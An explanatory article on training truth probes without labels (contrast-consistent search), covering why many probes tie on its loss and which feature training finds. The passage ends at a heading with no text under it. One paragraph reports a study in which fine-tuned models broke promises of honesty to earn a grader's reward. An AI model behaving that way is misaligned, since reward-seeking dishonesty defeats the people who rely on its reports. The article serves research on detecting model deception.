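# Choosing among equally consistent truth probes without labels

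## Truth probes and how they are trained without labels

A truth probe is a small classifier that labels a statement true or false using the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Most truth probes learn from examples that people have marked as true or false. In 2022, researchers showed how to train one without labels by searching the model's internal numbers for a feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its denial. Truth has this property, but so do many other features, so the search can find several probes that score equally well on its own measure but disagree about which statements are true. How to choose among them without labels is an open problem that overlaps with the much older study of clustering.

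### What a probe reads

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds information from earlier tokens to the vectors of later ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of the word "bat", whose vector may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Researchers call the vector at a given layer and token the model's activations.

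A linear probe multiplies each number in that vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the total measures how far along that direction a text lies. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate probe to each layer without changing the network, which is why they compared probes to thermometers. A probe that does well shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, but not that the network uses it.

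With labels, truth is fairly easy to read from a model's activations. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 experiment by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who used labels to train a classifier on the layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and got 94% of test statements right. A probe like this might be picking up on wording, however. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with a classifier that uses only the words. After training on comparisons of numbers and testing on Spanish-English translations, the wording classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.97.

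In the same comparison, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements got 7% right on a model with 13 billion parameters. This is far worse than guessing because the probe separated true statements from false ones well but swapped their labels. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the same test gave 55%. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) similarly reports that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, because truth occupies more than one direction.

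### Why anyone would do without labels

People cannot supply labels for some of the questions that matter most. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a model that predicts what a set of cameras will record. If a plan tampers with the cameras, the screens look fine, and someone who labels outcomes by watching them will mark the plan as good, though the model may well hold the information that something is wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the two things a probe might learn from such labels. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Both fit the labels when the judges are right, but only the simulator fits them when the judges are wrong. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) give the same reason for sometimes avoiding human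 labels altogether in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for training such probes.

Asking the model what is true is not a safe substitute for labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people can reproduce their mistakes, and that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may produce errors the raters miss. There is now fairly direct evidence that a model's outputs can depend on the reward it expects. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned copies of it on invented documents. Copies whose documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time, compared with 9%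 for copies whose documents described a grader that rewards honesty. The gap was much smaller for an earlier version from the same run, at 40% against 24%.

A probe might still fail to recover the truth from such a model. Burns and colleagues did not test their method on models that actively lie, and they note that it requires a model that can work out whether a statement is true and does so while processing it.

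### Contrast pairs and normalisation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, takes yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a question about the review "I loved this movie". The researcher runs the model on both texts and stores the activations at the last token of each. One text in the pair is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which is which.

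The trouble is that the two texts also differ in their last word, and a probe could give them opposite verdicts simply by reading it off. So before training, Burns and colleagues compute the average activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, and then do the same for the "No" texts. (They also rescale the activations, which matters less.)

A made-up example, in which each text is represented by a single number, shows what the subtraction does. Suppose a final "Yes" contributes 10 and a final "No" contributes 0, while a true text adds 1 and a false text subtracts 1. A question whose right answer is yes then gives 11 for its "Yes" text and −1 for its "No" text. A question whose right answer is no gives 9 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". If the set holds equally many of each kind of question, the "Yes" texts average 10 and the "No" texts average 0. Subtracting each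 average from its own texts leaves +1 and −1 for the first question and −1 and +1 for the second, so the remaining number depends only on whether the text is true.

This depends on the mix of questions. If the right answer were always yes, the averages would be 11 and −1, and subtracting them would leave only zeros. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, using solutions to school mathematics problems. When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS did significantly worse than on a balanced set, as expected from the arithmetic. When every solution was incorrect, it did about as well or better. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect this, and it surprised the researchers too.

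### The CCS loss

The CCS probe is linear, with one addition: its total passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The output stands for the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the output on the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

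loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency. The probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to one, and the term grows as their sum moves away from one. A probe could bring this term to zero by uselessly outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalizes low confidence. It is the square of the smaller of the two outputs and reaches zero only when one of them is 0. The second term isn't enough by itself, because a probe could bring it to zero by outputting 0 for every text.

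To get an answer from a trained probe, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, then treat an average above 0.5 as one answer and an average below 0.5 as the other. In the table, an average above 0.5 is assumed to mean yes.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Averaged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 (yes) |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 (no) |
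| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 (neither) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 (neither) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (yes) |

In the first row, the outputs add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 too much, and the smaller output is 0.2. The loss is therefore 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Swapping the two outputs, as in the second row, reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. Swapping the outputs in every pair of a dataset likewise flips every answer without changing the loss. Laurito and colleagues call this sign ambiguity. Training can divide the questions into two groups, but it doesn't determine which group is the true one.

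Reversing the direction of a linear probe replaces each output p with 1 − p. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss as first published falls from 0.05 to 0.02, because its confidence term is small for outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrected this with a symmetrical version that takes the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Under that version, a probe and its reverse always have the same loss, which is 0.02 in this example.

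Burns and colleagues sketch a way to use logic to determine a probe's sign, meaning which of its two groups is the true one. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false, and whichever group the probe puts it in is the false one. In their own evaluation, they instead took whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, which requires the test labels.

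### What it achieved

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, including T5 and GPT-J, and ten datasets, from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one of the two options, averaged 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, which they treat as the ceiling.

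Putting a string of absurd wrong answers before the questions cut the accuracy of the answers given by UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is suggestive but less clear-cut than it looks, because a string of correct answers had much the same effect.

Those models are now small and old, and CCS is no longer the best method that works without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS scored 67% on school mathematics and 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A newer method scored 77% and 90.9% on the same tests. It uses the model's output probabilities to search for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

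### Two simpler probes

The first alternative to CCS drops the consistency requirement. For each pair, it subtracts the normalised activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text. In the made-up example, this gives +2 for a question whose answer is yes and −2 for a question whose answer is no. Real differences are vectors with many entries, so the method uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which they vary most, called the top principal component. The probe projects each difference onto that direction and splits the results at zero. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy this way, about a point less than with CCS. The method works when the differences vary more with truth than with anything else, which can depend on the token the activations come from. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested it on statements about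 which country a city is in, using activations from Llama-2-7B. The top component was 99% accurate at the answer word but only 51% accurate at the full stop directly after it, where the second component was 97% accurate.

Two-cluster k-means starts from the same differences. It places two centres at random, assigns each difference to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each step lowers the total squared distance between the differences and their centres. The clusters are unlabelled, so k-means has the same sign ambiguity, and a different random start can produce a different split. Farquhar and colleagues compared k-means with the principal-component probe and found that the two performed similarly in all their experiments.

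### Several splits, one score

All three methods divide a set of questions in two and score the division by the CCS loss, the variance along a direction, or the squared distance to the centres. That is clustering, and people who study clustering have long had to judge groupings without a right answer to compare them with. Burns and colleagues also searched for directions along which the differences form two tight clusters. They scored each direction by the variance within the two sides divided by the total variance, which is effectively a clustering criterion. This search averaged 70.2% accuracy.

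Farquhar and colleagues built datasets in which each film review comes with a remark that someone called Alice thinks it is positive or negative, chosen at random. Alice's opinion splits the contrast pairs as neatly as the truth does. Normalisation doesn't remove it because, like the truth, it matches "positive" in some pairs and "negative" in others. Suppose one probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 when the review is positive and 0.2 and 0.9 when it is negative, and a second probe does the same according to Alice's opinion. Both probes have a loss of 0.05 on every pair, but they disagree on about half the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions.

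Probes that tie in this way are the candidate probes to choose among. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed, so results vary between runs. To deal with this, Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. That rule cannot choose between probes with equal losses. The two probes above sort the same reviews differently but both score 0.05, so someone without labels cannot tell from the score which one is about the film.

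## Why many probes score equally well

The CCS loss is not defined in terms of truth, so a low loss is a sign of truth only if something else connects the two. Burns and colleagues argued that language models represent whether a text is true, because truth is useful for many tasks. They also argued that truth is consistent under negation and that few other features of a model are. Burns later added that a little more information should be enough to pick out truth from the few features that remain.

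The claims about truth itself hold up fairly well. The trouble starts with the claim that it has few rivals.

### Does a model represent truth?

CCS can only work if the model computes whether a statement is true while processing it, and there is good evidence that models sometimes do this even when they answer wrongly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors on mathematics questions when, and only when, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still read the correct answer from the activations on those prompts, even for problems harder than those in the probes' training data. This evidence covers only mathematics and one artificial kind of error.

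More recent work also suggests this. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that the newer method that outscored CCS on school mathematics and TruthfulQA is competitive with training on human labels, including when the task is to judge how helpful an answer is. So the method seems to draw out whichever concept the task calls for, which need not be truth.

A reader of a post in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues discuss their work on CCS objected that a model trained only to predict human text simulates people, so the closest thing it has to its own view is an average of human opinion. Burns had similarly guessed that the truth-like feature in the models of 2022 might represent only what a person would say is true. On questions with well-known answers, what people say is true mostly matches what is true, so a probe's accuracy on those questions can't show which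 of the two it detects.

For clear-cut questions, exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, but it is less certain that a model's internal estimates respect this. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a very capable system would have mostly coherent probabilities, because computing them is at least NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. CCS could still work, since its loss penalises inconsistency by degree and a roughly consistent feature still gets a low loss. But if the model's estimates of truth are only roughly consistent, a more consistent feature could get a lower loss.

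### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about what else can satisfy the loss. The first concerns a probe built from any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a review is positive, whether Alice likes the film, or whether the review contains an even number of letters. If h is the feature's value on a question, 1 for yes and 0 for no, the probe outputs p⁺ = h on the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h on the "No" text.

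The consistency term is (h + 1 − h − 1)², which is 0. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The averaged output is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)], which is h. The probe therefore has zero loss, and its answers match the chosen feature exactly.

A real probe never quite reaches this ideal, because a sigmoid's outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1. The second theorem shows that, for the symmetrical version of the loss, the tie exists at every loss. Given any probe and any other set of answers to the same questions, we can construct a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. Where the original probe already gives the chosen answer, its outputs stay the same. Where it doesn't, p⁺ becomes 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ becomes 1 − p⁻.

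The replacement leaves the loss on each pair unchanged. The sum of the two outputs stays the same distance from one, and the four numbers in the symmetrical confidence term only change places. So the probe now gives the chosen answers at the same loss. Sign ambiguity is the special case in which every pair is flipped, which reverses the whole probe.

For most of their datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to answer 600 yes-or-no questions, and by the second theorem, each can be produced by a probe with the same loss as the probe CCS returns.

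Neither proof involves the activations, however. The probes in the theorems can answer each question separately, as if from a lookup table, whereas a CCS probe has to produce all its answers from one set of weights. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that the rival probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. In their post, they argue that the burden of proof should fall on those who expect linear probes to find knowledge, since nobody has shown why such probes should find it and not many other things.

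### How much freedom a linear probe has

The number of these rivals that a linear probe can express depends on the number of contrast pairs and dimensions, and we can calculate it fairly exactly with basic linear algebra.

Suppose there are N pairs, and so 2N activation vectors. A linear probe turns each vector into a total. If the vectors were linearly independent, meaning that none was a weighted sum of the others, the probe could produce any set of totals with the right weights. Normalisation makes the "Yes" vectors add up to zero, so their totals must too, and the same holds for the "No" vectors. If the vectors are otherwise independent, they span 2N − 2 dimensions, and the probe can produce any totals that meet those two conditions.

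Now pick any labelling, with k questions marked yes and N − k marked no, and let M be a positive number.

- For a question marked yes, give the "Yes" text a total of (N − k)M.
- For a question marked no, give the "Yes" text a total of −kM.
- Give every "No" text the negative of its partner's total.

The "Yes" totals add up to k(N − k)M − (N − k)kM = 0, as required, so the "No" totals also add up to zero. The sigmoids of two opposite totals add up to one, so the consistency term is exactly zero. The confidence term shrinks towards zero as M grows.

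With three questions labelled yes, yes and no, and M set to 5, the totals for the "Yes" texts are 5, 5 and −10. The smaller output in each pair is then about 0.0067, 0.0067 and 0.00005, and the average loss is about 0.00003. The probe can produce every labelling except all yes and all no, because the totals must add up to zero and so can't all have the same sign. Moving the probe's threshold doesn't make those two labellings possible, since it shifts both texts of a pair the same way.

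Vectors can be this independent only if the activations have at least 2N − 2 dimensions. GPT-J has 4,096, which is enough for 2,049 pairs. With up to that many pairs, a linear probe can fit the truth, Alice's opinion or a series of coin flips with almost no loss, as long as the vectors have no further dependencies. Schouten and Bloem point out that the number of samples can easily be smaller than the number of dimensions.

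The guarantee doesn't cover all the original experiments. Fitting 600 pairs requires 1,198 dimensions, which GPT-J has, but UnifiedQA has only 1,024. Burns and colleagues also usually trained on about nine wordings of each question together. That makes about 5,400 pairs, too many for either model.

It also applies only to the pairs in the training set. A probe that fits coin flips will do badly on new questions, so we can detect it by its held-out loss. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion is harder to rule out, because her opinion follows a pattern that continues in new reviews.

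With more pairs than dimensions, a probe can score well using a competing feature only if the model represents more than the feature itself. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues ended both texts of each pair with the same random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". A probe that only detects "Banana" gives the same output for both texts, which the consistency term penalises. To score well, the probe's output has to be positive for a "Yes" text with "Banana" and a "No" text with "Shed", and negative for the other two combinations. No weighted sum of the separate features can do this, so the activations must already contain the combination.

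In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers said that plots of the activations showed two features and their combination on separate directions. The suggested reason is that this arrangement lets a model compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum. Another participant found this surprising as a general claim about language models, and the researcher agreed that the wider pattern was speculation.

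Whether "No" is true also depends on the word and the question together, so it is hard to see how a stricter normalisation could remove combinations like the one with "Banana" without also removing truth.

### A rival that nobody planted

Counting every possible labelling would exaggerate the problem if real datasets contained only one strong consistent feature. Schouten and Bloem found a way to check whether they do. They score a direction by projecting both texts of a pair onto it, multiplying the two results, adding up the products over all pairs, and reversing the sign. The score is high when the two texts of a pair tend to fall far from zero on opposite sides. Up to a constant factor, these scores are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the activations, so a single calculation, with no random starting point, returns the best direction, then the best one at right angles to it, and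 so on.

On Amazon reviews, the best direction in Llama-2-7B scored clearly higher than all the others, which is what CCS needs. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the scores declined much more gradually from the best direction down. In general, the more gradual the decline, the more the accuracy of CCS varied between random starts.

Two directions stood out on COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. The top direction tracked sentiment. In one example, a man cuts into a long queue, and the possible effects are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The texts with these answers scored 2.3 and −2.9. In another, a host serves dinner, and the guests either "went hungry" (3.2) or "were gracious" (−2.3). The more negative event scored higher in both examples, but it was the more plausible effect only in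 the first.

The top direction picked the right answer 53% of the time. The next one was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs, at 68%. The two events to choose between tend to differ in how pleasant they are, so the data contained sentiment without anyone planting it. Schouten and Bloem needed the labels to tell which direction was which.

### Untrained probes and twenty directions

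A few equally consistent probes would be tolerable if it were easy to choose among them. Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns the reply that one could list the truth-like features and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Burns had in mind features such as what the model takes to be true and what a person would say. Questions that no person can answer would separate these two, because the feature for human opinion should stay near 50% while the model's own view is confident. Burns expected the choice to require one to three bits of information and thought that even ten might be manageable. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits pick out one candidate from 1,024.

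Experiments from 2023, which Farquhar and colleagues cite and build on, suggested that the number was higher. The researcher who ran them used UnifiedQA and GPT-J and kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

The researcher first found that untrained probes with random weights were already very accurate, though CCS did better. This is partly because the researcher, like Burns and colleagues, used the test labels to choose each probe's sign. If a probe's answers were coin flips, this choice would raise its expected accuracy on 400 test questions only from 50% to about 52%. But a random direction often has some correlation with truth, positive or negative, and choosing the sign then turns an accuracy of 35% into 65%. Normalised contrast pairs make such correlations likely, because the two texts in a pair differ in little besides which one is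 true.

Farquhar and colleagues used random probes as a baseline in their own experiments. An accuracy of 65% or 70% looks like a success for the consistency loss when compared with guessing, but an untrained probe may score about as well.

The researcher then ran CCS repeatedly on the same data, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets pooled, accuracy fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second, and it declined only slightly over 20 rounds.

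Specifying one of these 20 directions would take between four and five bits, but blends of them tended to be accurate too. If a blend can include or leave out each direction, there are 2²⁰ blends, a little over a million, and specifying one takes 20 bits. The researcher therefore concluded that finding the right direction takes at least 20 bits.

### Different directions, same answers

The estimate of 20 bits counts directions, but a choice between two probes matters only if they give different answers. Since each question has only two possible answers, two probes disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Two probes with 91% accuracy are each wrong on 9% of the questions, so they disagree on at most 18% and agree on at least 82%. They would agree on about 84% if their errors were independent, and on every question if they made the same errors.

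If all million blends were 91% accurate, they would give mostly the same answers, and one picked at random would be wrong 9% of the time. Choosing between truth and Alice's opinion takes only one bit, but the two agree on only about half the reviews, so a mistake there makes the probe useless for judging films.

A single feature can be detected along many directions. Suppose an activation vector has 20 numbers, each equal to +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, plus a little independent random noise. A probe that uses only the first number is almost always right, and so is a probe that uses only the second. The two probes' directions are at right angles, yet both detect the same feature.

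The guarantee of agreement weakens quickly as accuracy falls. Two probes with accuracies a and b must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the questions. If both score 71%, the average for CCS in the original tests, they must agree on only 42% of the questions and could disagree on the other 58%.

A probe's accuracy also applies only to the statements in the test. Schouten and Bloem studied statements that place a city in a country, some of them negated. In Llama-2-7B, they found one direction that separates true statements from false ones, and another, at right angles to it, that separates them by whether the claim would be true without the "not". For example, "Paris is not in Italy" is true, but "Paris is in Italy" is false. The two directions should give the same answers on statements without a "not" and opposite answers on negated ones. A test with only affirmative statements therefore could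 not tell them apart, however accurate both probes were.

Testing whether two probes track the same feature requires questions on which the possible features would lead to different answers. Neither the angle between the probes nor their agreement on a single dataset shows this.

### One removal that destroys everything

Another result from the 2023 experiments seemed to point to a single truth direction. The researcher found the direction from false to true by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, then removed each activation's component along that direction. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%, which is chance. By contrast, removing the direction that CCS had found lowered accuracy for UnifiedQA by only one percentage point. The researcher concluded that a single direction contains all the information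 that linear probes can use.

Others objected that this might reflect linear algebra rather than language models. The made-up vector of 20 numbers shows how that could happen. The direction from false to true weights all 20 numbers equally, so removing it means subtracting their average from each one. That cancels the +1 or −1 they share and leaves only noise. Removing the first number, by contrast, leaves 19 copies of the same information. A single feature can therefore produce both the long series of accurate directions and the sudden collapse.

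A more general argument applies to probes trained with labels. After the removal, true and false statements have the same average activation, so any linear probe gives the two groups the same average total. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a group's totals is never lower than the loss at their average. A linear probe therefore can't achieve a lower training loss than one that gives every statement the same output. This holds for any data, not just neural network activations. The CCS loss isn't convex, so the argument doesn't cover CCS directly.

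The researcher agreed that nothing here was special to neural networks, but replied that the collapse isn't inevitable, because averages are sensitive to outliers. Suppose 90% of true statements lie at +1 and 10% at −9, and false statements are the mirror image. Both groups average zero, but a split at zero still sorts 90% of the statements correctly. The collapse is therefore modest evidence about how these activations are distributed, and it doesn't show that the model has only one truth-like feature.

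### Few beliefs or many?

A model could still have many belief-like features that give different answers. Burns expected few of them because most would be useless to the model. A model may benefit from representing whether a claim is true, or whether a typical person would accept it, but it rarely needs to represent whether Bill Gates would accept it unless the prompt requires it.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from features for superstitions and for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. The model could store a great many of these features through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

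Their post adds that a very capable system might simulate an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about exactly the point in question, because working out what would follow if it were wrong is a useful way to reason. Burns's test with questions that no person can answer would not expose a feature that represents this agent's beliefs, because the agent could know more than people do.

The evidence for this is thin. Farquhar and colleagues built a dataset of propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, to test whether CCS would pick up those beliefs. They mostly got inaccurate probes that were inconsistent with one another. They suggest several possible reasons, including a bug and the limits of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 that they mainly used. They were less confident in their hypothesis after the experiment, but most of them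 still put the chance that it is right at 90–95%, and one put it at 75%. Burns's expectation of few features hasn't been tested directly either, and rests on an argument about usefulness.

In an extreme version of the case for many features, a model has d dimensions and knows d facts. Stating fact 5 sets the fifth entry of the activation vector to +1, and denying it sets that entry to −1. All other entries are zero. Any direction whose entries are all +1 or −1 then gives each fact and its denial opposite values. There are 2ᵈ such directions, and each labels a different set of the facts as true. One reply is that no model can have that many features, because the number of features can grow no faster than the number of parameters.

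The reply is about a limit on how many features a model can compute, but the CCS loss also accepts blends that the model never uses. In this example, the blends disagree about the facts, unlike the million blends on UnifiedQA. A search that lists everything with a low loss would include all these blends, so Burns's plan also needs a way to restrict the list to features that the model uses.

Even a short list of candidate probes might not include one that tracks the truth. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that some features appear only under particular prompts and that the model's own knowledge may be one of them. They say they would change their minds about methods of this kind if there were an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the recovered features, or if there were evidence that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents they simulate.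 Without a way to tell whether the model's knowledge is on the list, a rule that picks the best candidate could be choosing among wrong ones.

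## Which feature training tends to find

When many probes have the same loss, which one training finds depends on the starting weights and on how the activations are arranged. In experiments, training usually finds a salient feature, meaning one that accounts for a lot of the variation in the activations. Truth is often salient, but another consistent feature may be more salient.

According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), normalisation removes one rival feature by subtracting the averages. That feature is the final word, the most salient difference between the two texts of a pair. Training then tends to find the most salient of the consistent features that remain.

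### Why the loss favours high variance

The consistency term is zero whenever a CCS probe gives the two texts of a pair opposite totals, whether these are 0.1 and −0.1 or 5 and −5. The confidence term, however, depends on the size of the totals, because a sigmoid's output is close to 0 or 1 only when the total is far from zero.

A total can be large because the weights are large or because the activations vary a lot along the probe's direction. Suppose the two texts of each pair lie at 1 and −1 along one direction, depending on which is true, and at 3 and −3 along another, depending on which Alice believes. Both features are perfectly consistent. If each probe's weights have length 1, the truth probe's smaller output is about 0.27, which gives a loss of about 0.07, and the opinion probe's is about 0.05, which gives a loss of about 0.002.

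Tripling the truth probe's weights would also reduce its loss to 0.002, so the tie returns if the weights can grow without limit. But training changes the weights in small steps, each adding a weighted sum of activation vectors. The weights therefore tend to grow fastest along directions where the activations vary most, and after a limited number of steps the probe is likely to point mostly along those directions.

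Schouten and Bloem proposed that the confidence term pulls probes towards high-variance directions, and tested this by training with each term of the loss separately. They used Llama-2-7B, five datasets on which CCS works well, and 30 random starts for each. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Dataset | Full CCS loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
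| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Dropping the consistency term lowered performance by at most 6 points, while dropping the confidence term lowered it by 26 to 35. This fits poorly with the original account of CCS, in which consistency identifies the truth and the confidence term only stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

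Schouten and Bloem also tested whether the confidence term does more than stop a probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. They blocked both ways a linear probe can do this by fixing the length of the weights, so that it couldn't shrink to zero, and removing every direction along which the training activations don't vary. With the consistency term alone, accuracy still ranged only from 58% to 74%.

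They then compared the probes' directions with the top principal components on the film reviews. Probes trained only for consistency pointed almost entirely away from the high-variance components, and adding the confidence term brought them closer. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the very first component. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For two random directions in a space this large, it is usually within a few hundredths of zero.)

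High variance is useful up to a point. If the activations barely vary along a direction, both of the probe's outputs stay near 0.5 and add up to one whatever the texts are about, so their consistency is uninformative. Schouten and Bloem conclude that along a good direction, the sum of the two totals is small compared with how much they vary. The confidence term selects for this only roughly, and it favours high-variance directions even when truth lies along a lower-variance one.

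### What consistency still contributes

Principal component analysis has no separate consistency term, but it rewards consistency indirectly. Write A and B for the totals of the two texts in a pair. The variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Cov(A, B), the covariance, is positive if the totals tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Suppose A and B each have a variance of 1. Their difference has a variance of 0 if they are always equal, 2 if they are unrelated and 4 if they are always opposite. A consistent direction therefore has an advantage, but an inconsistent one can overtake it by having more than twice the variance.

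Something like this may explain why the top component did so badly at the full stop after a statement. On the statements about cities, the top component was no better than guessing, while the median CCS run was 98% accurate. On Amazon reviews, the top component was 53% accurate and the median CCS run 93%. So the consistency term can steer a probe away from a salient direction that isn't consistent, but it can't help choose between two salient directions that are both consistent.

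### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues tested which feature training finds by planting competing features in prompts. They used T5-11B, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla. The questions came from IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and DBpedia (choosing the topic of a text). They trained every kind of probe with 50 seeds, on both ordinary and altered prompts, and reported all the seeds instead of only the one with the lowest loss. They scored the probes against both the right answers and the planted feature.

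In the first experiment, which added "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews and used Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods fell to about 50% accuracy on the reviews. The principal-component probe and k-means tracked the random word instead. The CCS probes split into two groups depending on the seed. A substantial number identified the word with 100% accuracy. The others did not, but they did not track the truth either, since CCS was at chance on the reviews.

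The same two words had a different effect on Chinchilla on DBpedia, where the right answer lay along the top principal component and the random word lay along the second. The principal-component probe and k-means classified the topics well, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the random word. This is good evidence that salience determines which feature training tends to find, because the planted feature was the same on both datasets but the feature favored by training changed with the order of the components.

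The split among CCS seeds suggests that a feature's salience affects how likely training is to find it but doesn't determine the result. The principal-component probe always returns the direction with the most variance. CCS starts from random weights, and a start that happens to be closer to a less salient feature may lead training to that feature.

Training can also miss truth without clearly finding another feature. On DBpedia with T5-11B, every unsupervised method was near chance, although a probe trained with labels could solve the task. A linear probe could read the answer from the activations, but the answer may not have been salient enough to find without labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes another way a truth probe can fail while the truth remains linearly recoverable. This happens when the probe's training data doesn't distinguish the truth from the answer the model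 was told to give.

### A character's stated opinion

People are unlikely to end half their questions with "Banana" by accident, so the second experiment used a more natural feature, Alice's randomly chosen opinion of each review. The prompt introduced her as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. On Chinchilla, the CCS seeds no longer split between features. Like the other unsupervised methods, CCS predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at classifying the reviews themselves.

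One remark from Alice was enough to make the probes track her opinion on Chinchilla and T5-11B. The effect was weaker on T5-FLAN-XXL, so the researchers had Alice repeat her view in several ways, including "It's clearly positive." With enough repetitions, the probes tracked her opinion on this model too, although the CCS results varied more across seeds. Repeating an opinion doesn't make it more consistent across a contrast pair, since one text agrees with Alice and the other disagrees however often she states her view. Repetition probably does make the opinion more salient, so its effect is hard to explain by consistency alone.

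It isn't clear that these probes detected an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe would give the same answers if it only checked whether two words match. If Alice thinks a review is "positive", only the text that ends in "positive" repeats her word. A feature for matching words would pass the consistency test without representing what Alice believes. This weakens the experiment as evidence that probes detect the beliefs of simulated characters. It is still evidence that probes can miss the truth, because a probe that checks for matching words doesn't detect whether the review is actually positive either.

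### A character who is wrong about companies

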